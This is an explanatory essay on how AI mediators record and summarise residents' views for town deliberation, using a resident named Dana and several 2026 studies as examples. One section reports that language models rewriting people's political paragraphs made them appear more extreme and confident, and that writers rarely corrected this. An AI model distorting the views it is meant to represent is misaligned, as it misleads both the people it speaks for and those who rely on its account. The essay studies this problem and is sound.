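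A program can't record a gap in someone's preferences by giving both options the same score. Suppose a person can't rank staying in their country against moving to a new one, and the new country then offers a moving grant of $100. They certainly prefer moving with the grant to moving without it, so if the two options had been tied, the grant would make moving the better one. But $100 is unlikely to settle a choice between freedom and security, so they probably still can't rank staying against moving.

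| Option | Score if gaps count as ties |
|---|---|
| Stay | 5 |
| Move | 5 |
| Move with $100 | Must be 5 (still a gap with staying) and above 5 (better than moving) |

No number meets both requirements. If the program enters 5.1, it records a preference for leaving the country that the person doesn't have. Tan and colleagues cite experiments showing that real people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function can only approximate what a person wants.

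Voting systems can also record preferences that nobody expressed. Habermolt needs a complete ranking from every agent, so when someone adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of each existing ranking. That may be a reasonable starting point, but until agents move the statement, the result depends partly on comparisons that nobody made.

Other formats can keep gaps and conditions. Each choice can have a range instead of a number, say 3 to 8 for staying and 4 to 7 for moving, with the program drawing no conclusion when the ranges overlap. A conditional preference network instead stores preferences as rules. Dana's would need only two: if the schools teach civics, 16 is better than 18, and if they don't, 18 is better than 16. But ranges may leave a program unable to choose, and the number of rules grows as more issues depend on one another.

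#### Rankings without reasons

Even a complete and accurate ranking leaves out the person's reasons for it. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that a system without this information is unlikely to extend a person's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse.

Suppose the council proposes letting sixteen-year-olds vote if they attend one council meeting first. Dana's ranking doesn't include this option or show where it would go. But her paragraph shows that she worries about young people not knowing what the council does. Someone who has read it could guess that she would prefer the new option to lowering the age with no preparation, and could ask whether one meeting is enough. For a town that expects new proposals, losing people's reasons may matter more than small errors in the ranking.

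### When less information predicts better

Leaving details out of a record can sometimes improve a model's predictions, which makes the measured loss negative. An ideal reader would never predict better from the shorter record, because it could always produce that record from the full text. But irrelevant details can mislead real models, as shared wording misleads embedding models.

In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) tried to predict whether people would buy particular products at a given price, using each person's answers to 500 survey questions. A program learned from 20 people and 20 products which answers mattered for these predictions. It selected seven questions, four about restraint in spending and three about wanting distinctive brands, plus a written rule for when each applies.

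The researchers then tested this short record on 30 other people and 20 other products, with GPT-5.4 Nano making the predictions. People had answered the purchase questions twice, some time apart, and their two sets of answers agreed 85% of the time. Nano's accuracy on the two sets was 57.3% and 55.8% when it read the full survey transcript, and 62.3% and 62.6% when it read the short record. Three other models also read the full transcript, and none did significantly better than Nano did with the seven answers in the short record.

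Some of the gain may come from the rule rather than from leaving information out, since the model with the full transcript had no rule based on other people's purchases. The record's seven answers about spending and brands would also reveal very little about Dana's views on subjects other than shopping, such as the voting age.

Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) also tested a more general format in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*. They sorted each person's survey answers into a profile with three parts: background, how they make decisions, and what they value. Across 120 items and 100 people, two small models were about 1.2 percentage points more accurate with the profile than with the full transcript.

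To test whether the benefit came only from short records being easier to use, the researchers also had a model write a free-form profile of the same length. The three-part profile was 1.05 points better than the free-form one with one model and 0.57 points better with the other, and only the larger difference was statistically significant. Deleting the headings made no detectable difference. The part about what people value contributed most of the benefit, so the schema seems to have helped mainly by directing the extracting model to the right information.

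The advantage is small and comes largely from questions about buying products, which made up a third of the items. When the researchers gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, only the larger model's overall gain over the full transcript remained significant. Both studies also began with survey answers, so while they show that selecting and organising information can help a model, they don't show that a form would have captured more than Dana's paragraph did.

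### Who bears the loss

Free text also favours people who express themselves well. In the study of summaries, people who felt outnumbered tended to write less confidently or clearly, which may have made their views easier to overlook. Anthis and colleagues' agents gained influence by writing longer messages. An "agree" vote counts the same from everyone who can read the statement, however well they write.

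An average can hide this. Suppose 80 of 100 residents write clearly and 20 don't, and there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each person's answer to a later question. These numbers are invented:

| | Bits from a clear writer | Bits from an unclear writer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.84** |
| Vote on a related statement | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

An organiser who looks only at the average would choose paragraphs, and a mediator would then know very little about a fifth of the town.

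Park and colleagues' revised study contains some evidence of uneven losses, though not specifically about writing. The gap in the model's accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 7.9 percentage points when the model had only demographics, 6.9 with interviews and 4.5 with survey answers. Only the survey gap was significantly smaller than the gap with demographics. Participants' consistency over two weeks also differed by 5.2 points between political groups, so some of the unevenness does not come from the model. Between racial groups, all the gaps were small, from 1.8 to 3.6 points, but the gap with interviews was significantly wider than the gap with demographics.

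The interviews were spoken, so skill at writing can't explain these differences. Some people may have told the interviewer less than others, or the model may have interpreted some people's answers less accurately. A town could check for the same problem by using residents' paragraphs to predict how a sample of them would vote, asking that sample to vote, and comparing the prediction errors for short and long texts or for native and non-native speakers.

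## Keeping text and structure together

Most of these losses become permanent only if somebody throws the text away. A town can store Dana's paragraph beside the table, run programs on the table, and go back to her words whenever an entry looks doubtful. How much this helps depends on what has gone wrong. The clerk's schema may have no field for her condition. A model may enter the wrong value, such as "oppose". Or a record that was correct in March may be out of date by June because a trial has convinced her that the class doesn't work.

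### Linking entries to their sources

The simplest safeguard is to store each entry with the words it came from. "Civics class: support" would then link to "but only if the schools teach civics first". Anyone who followed the link would see that the entry records a condition as a separate wish.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) built a much larger linked record from 20 years of votes, speeches and party documents in the Swiss parliament. It covers 138 lawmakers from six parties and consists of knowledge graphs, which store information as nodes joined by labelled links. Each lawmaker has a separate graph for each topic, such as tax policy or environmental law.

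GPT-4o-mini builds the graphs. It first lists the political conflicts in each document, such as higher spending against austerity, and the groups a policy would affect, such as part-time workers. Further prompts merge duplicates to produce two fixed lists. In a second pass, the model writes three policy nodes for each document. Each node contains a short description, a conflict and some affected groups from the lists, and the lawmaker's position (supports, opposes or abstains). Fixed types of link connect the policy to its document, to a vote and to the affected groups.

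Finally, the system merges nodes that seem to describe the same policy, such as "Pension Age Increase" and "Statutory Retirement Age Reform", but only if the lawmaker took the same position on both and both policies affect the same groups. If Dana supported a lower voting age in one text and opposed it in another, the two nodes would stay separate. But if she supported it in both and mentioned the civics class in only one, the system could merge them, because the schema has no field for conditions. The merged node would still link to both texts, so a reader could find the condition there.

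The links in these graphs lead to whole documents rather than to sentences. That hardly matters for a paragraph like Dana's, but checking an entry against a long parliamentary speech takes a lot of work. The system also translated the German, French and Italian sources into English before extracting from them, so a careful reader would have to go back to the original.

### From linked records to a party statement

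Gudiño-Rosero used the graphs to draft statements for whole parties on 12 proposals that went to a popular vote. An AI agent for each lawmaker breaks a new proposal into three policies and searches the lawmaker's graph for similar ones. It retrieves up to three each that the lawmaker voted for, voted against and abstained on, and uses these to write a statement of the lawmaker's position. The agent also receives the lawmaker's actual vote on the new proposal, so it has to infer only the reasons.

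A mediator model then drafts four party statements of at most 200 tokens each. Each agent reports what each draft gets right, omits and distorts, and adds a one-sentence verdict, which a program converts into a rating from 1 to 5. The draft with the highest average rating wins. The process runs for five rounds, and the agents' comments on each winning draft feed into the next round. When Gudiño-Rosero removed the mediator and let the agents write the drafts themselves, the results were worse for all three parties tested.

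The measure of success is coverage, the share of a party's factions whose agents give a statement an average rating of at least 3.75. If two of a party's four factions reach that level, its coverage is 0.5, however large the factions are. The same agents rated the party's own press release on each proposal. The table gives the number of proposals on which the drafts had significantly higher coverage than the press release. The last column shows how strongly the agents' ratings of press releases correlated with ratings based on the same lawmakers' speeches about the proposal.

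| Party | Drafts had higher coverage | Correlation with speech-based ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | not given |

The comparison favours the drafts, because the mediator could revise them to suit the agents that rated them. The parties' press officers had no such help, and a press release also has to persuade voters and make the party look united. No lawmakers rated the texts, and the low correlations for The Centre and the Swiss People's Party suggest that their agents were poor substitutes for them, so The Centre's nine out of ten is weak evidence. When Gudiño-Rosero rated the press releases from speeches instead, the Liberals' result fell from nine out of ten to three out of seven.

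One published example also shows that a broader statement can lose specific figures. The Centre opposed a climate fund and said in its press release that the fund would cost up to 9.5 billion francs a year and that the government already spent about 2 billion on climate and energy. The generated statement added concerns about the cantons, household finances and centralisation, but it contained no figures.

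### Combining views before writing

Links let people check individual entries, but when a language model drafts a statement from hundreds of them, it still determines whose view prevails. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed rule to determine this, and the language model only to write up the result.

A large model, Qwen 2.5 72B, read about 94 reviews of each film and recorded whether each critic was positive or negative about seven aspects, such as plot, script and pacing. A program then compared every possible set of seven verdicts with the critics' verdicts and picked the set that disagreed with them least. Another model turned each verdict into a short sentence and combined the sentences into a paragraph.

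If *w*ⱼ is the proposed verdict on aspect *j* (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and *c*ⱼ is what a critic recorded, the program minimises

*D*(*w*) = Σ over critics Σ over aspects |*w*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ|

and skips any blanks. Here is the same calculation for the town, with two fields and invented entries.

| | Lower the voting age | Schools teach civics |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 1 |
| Omar | 1 | blank |
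| Ruth | 1 | 0 |
| Piotr | 0 | 1 |
| Lena | 0 | 1 |

| Possible result | Total disagreement |
|---|---|
| Lower the age, with the class | **3** |
| Keep it at 18, with the class | 4 |
| Lower the age, without the class | 5 |
| Keep it at 18, without the class | 6 |

The rule picks a lower voting age and a civics class. A majority vote on each column gives the same answer, by 3–2 and 3–1, because the total is a sum over separate fields. The program can therefore minimise each field on its own, and the verdict that more people support always has the smaller distance. Aghaebe and colleagues present the method as an alternative to majority voting, but the version they describe for films amounts to a majority vote on each aspect whenever critics' entries are 0 or 1.

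The method differs from majority voting if the designers add constraints that link the fields. In List and Pettit's example of the three judges, a constraint can require that the defendant is liable exactly when there was a valid contract and a breach. This rules out the contradictory majority result. But three of the four consistent results tie, with a total disagreement of 4 each, and they differ on whether the defendant is liable, so the court would still need a way to break the tie.

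In the town's case, the model that writes the summary would receive only two 1s. It might write, "Residents want to lower the voting age and have schools teach civics." It couldn't tell from its input that the first vote was 3–2, or that Dana wants the lower age only with the class. The town could easily preserve the split by also giving the model the vote counts. To preserve Dana's condition, it would have to add another field or include her original words.

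### When the writing model is weak

For comparison, the researchers used Fusion-of-N, a prompting method in which models combine the reviews while writing. GPT-4.1 graded all the summaries from 1 to 10 on coverage, which is how completely a summary includes the important opinions, and contrast, which is how clearly it shows disagreement between reviewers.

| Writing model | Coverage: combined while writing | Coverage: combined first | Contrast: combined while writing | Contrast: combined first |
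|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Combining opinions first made a large difference to the coverage scores of the two LLaMA models and almost none to those of the others. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did as well as GPT-5. Some of the LLaMA models' low scores also reflect a failure to do the task at all. In the published example, both produced programming instructions instead of a summary. In the "combined first" columns, a model with 72 billion parameters had already processed the opinions, so the small models only had to write up seven verdicts.

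GPT-5's contrast score fell from 6.66 to 5.13 when it worked from combined verdicts, which makes sense because the verdicts no longer show where critics disagreed. The other models' scores above 6 are harder to explain. The grader may have given them credit for contrasts between aspects of a film, such as good acting and a weak plot, even though these aren't disagreements between people. The researchers read summaries for 50 films themselves and found broadly the same pattern as the grader.

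Given these results, a town with access to a capable model has little reason to expect that combining views first will improve its summaries. A stronger argument for combining them first is that anyone can redo the sum and check which verdict won.

### Letting participants contest their record

Dana is better placed than any clerk to notice that her condition is missing. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a system that would let participants trace and challenge what a mediator writes about them. The paper includes a plan for a study, but nobody has yet reported a trial.

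The system would split each draft statement into short clauses and score how closely each clause matches each contribution. It would then run a "knockout" test by removing a contribution, regenerating the clause and measuring how much the wording changes. Dana could ask which clauses her paragraph had influenced, and a reader could ask whose contributions had influenced a particular clause.

The knockout test can miss people's influence when many of them make the same point. If 30 residents ask for a civics class, removing any one of them probably changes nothing, so the test would suggest that none of them had any influence. The system could remove all 30 together, but somebody would have to decide who belongs in the group.

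A participant who felt misrepresented could flag a clause and explain the problem in up to 100 words. The system would offer two or three other wordings and pass unresolved disputes to a human facilitator. The target time for a review would be four hours. Each person could make three challenges per round, or nearly five if they belonged to a small and underrepresented group.

In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 objects that their main point was wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and chooses a new wording. The other 188 may not accept the stronger demand, but they could vote on the final statement.

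### Whether people correct what a model writes

A right to correct the record is useful only if people notice errors and bother to fix them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 1,501 UK adults. Each participant considered three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A language model then wrote its own paragraph from one of these three inputs, and participants were asked to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

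Writers edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. But when separate readers rated both versions without knowing which was which, the model's paragraphs made the writers seem more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8).

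The shift in extremity is small, and some writers may have thought the text was close enough. Still, most writers said they didn't want AI to make their views look more extreme, and then approved paragraphs that did. In a follow-up with 669 people, warnings about such distortions had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly help either.

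Writers whose own paragraphs seemed less confident than 90% of the others gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those near the top gained fewer than 3. A model might drop the "I think" from Dana's sentence "I think a proper class would fix that", and she might approve the result because it reads well.

The experiment also gives direct evidence for keeping the original text. Averaged over 20 rating scales, the model's paragraphs shifted readers' impressions by 10.5 points when the model had received only the writer's score, and by 10.2 when it had received the list of reasons. When the model had the writer's full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points if it was told to improve the paragraph and 4.8 if it was told to rewrite it. A mediator describing Dana's view to others should therefore work from her words rather than her row in the table.

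### Which failures each design catches

| | Missing field | Wrong value | Changed mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to source text | Yes, if someone reads the source | Yes, if someone reads the source | No |
| Fixed rule before writing | No | No | Only after someone updates the record |
| Participant checks the record | Sometimes | Large errors, probably | Yes, if the system asks again |

Applying a fixed rule can't reveal any of these failures by itself, because the rule is applied to the table as it is. It even hides a missing entry, since the program skips blanks and still returns a complete set of verdicts. But a fixed rule makes a wrong value easier to trace. If the clerk changes Dana's entry for the voting age from 1 to 0, the result flips from 3–2 to 2–3, and anyone can see that her entry decided it. The town could use this to choose which entries to check against the text.

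A link can mislead people when someone has changed their mind. If Dana now doubts that the class would work, a clerk who checks her old entry against her old sentence will still find that they match. *Habermolt* has a similar problem. Its weekly email features the action that seems most likely to misrepresent the user, but a language model picks it by comparing the agent's actions with the agent's stored memory of the user. An agent that faithfully follows an outdated memory will therefore seem to represent the user accurately. Editing the memory changes what the agent does in every deliberation, but users have to realise that it needs editing.

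The system has to ask people again to detect a change of mind, and it should keep the old entry with its date. Zaghouani's proposal keeps successive versions of the links between clauses and contributions. When a lawmaker changes position, the Swiss graphs contain two separate entries. But agents search for past policies by similarity and vote, not by date, so a vote from 2004 can count as much as one from 2023.

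### Reading time and privacy

A clerk reading 200 words a minute could check the records of a town of 1,000 in three hours if each resident wrote 36 words, the length of Dana's paragraph. Checking a random 100 records would take 18 minutes. Challenges could take longer to read. If every resident used all three challenges and wrote 100 words for each, a facilitator would have 25 hours of reading per round, far more than the four-hour target. If one resident in 20 made a single challenge of that length, the reading would take 25 minutes.

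Nobody has tested the system, but Zaghouani estimates that with 500 participants, the computing for one deliberation would take about half an hour, the facilitators' review would take another half-hour, and the models would cost $8. With 50,000 participants, the links and knockout tests alone would take about 30 hours unless the system ran them in parallel, and the review would take more than a day.

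Privacy is harder to protect, because a link is useful only if it leads back to what a particular person said. Removing Dana's name wouldn't hide her from neighbours who know that she coaches. The 12 people who asked for accessible transport might be just as easy to recognise. Zaghouani acknowledges that detailed attribution may discourage people from speaking candidly, and proposes deleting unneeded data after the deliberation and letting participants choose who can see their links.

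The Swiss graphs contain only the public records of elected politicians. Even so, Gudiño-Rosero chose to represent parties rather than individual politicians to the public, partly because a detailed model of one politician could help someone manipulate them. A linked record of a resident's beliefs, values and doubts would carry the same risk, and residents haven't chosen public life. The town could show Dana all of her own links, let a few clerks see the links they need to settle a dispute, and publish only the counts. Outsiders could redo the calculations, but they would have to take the clerks' word that the entries match what people wrote.
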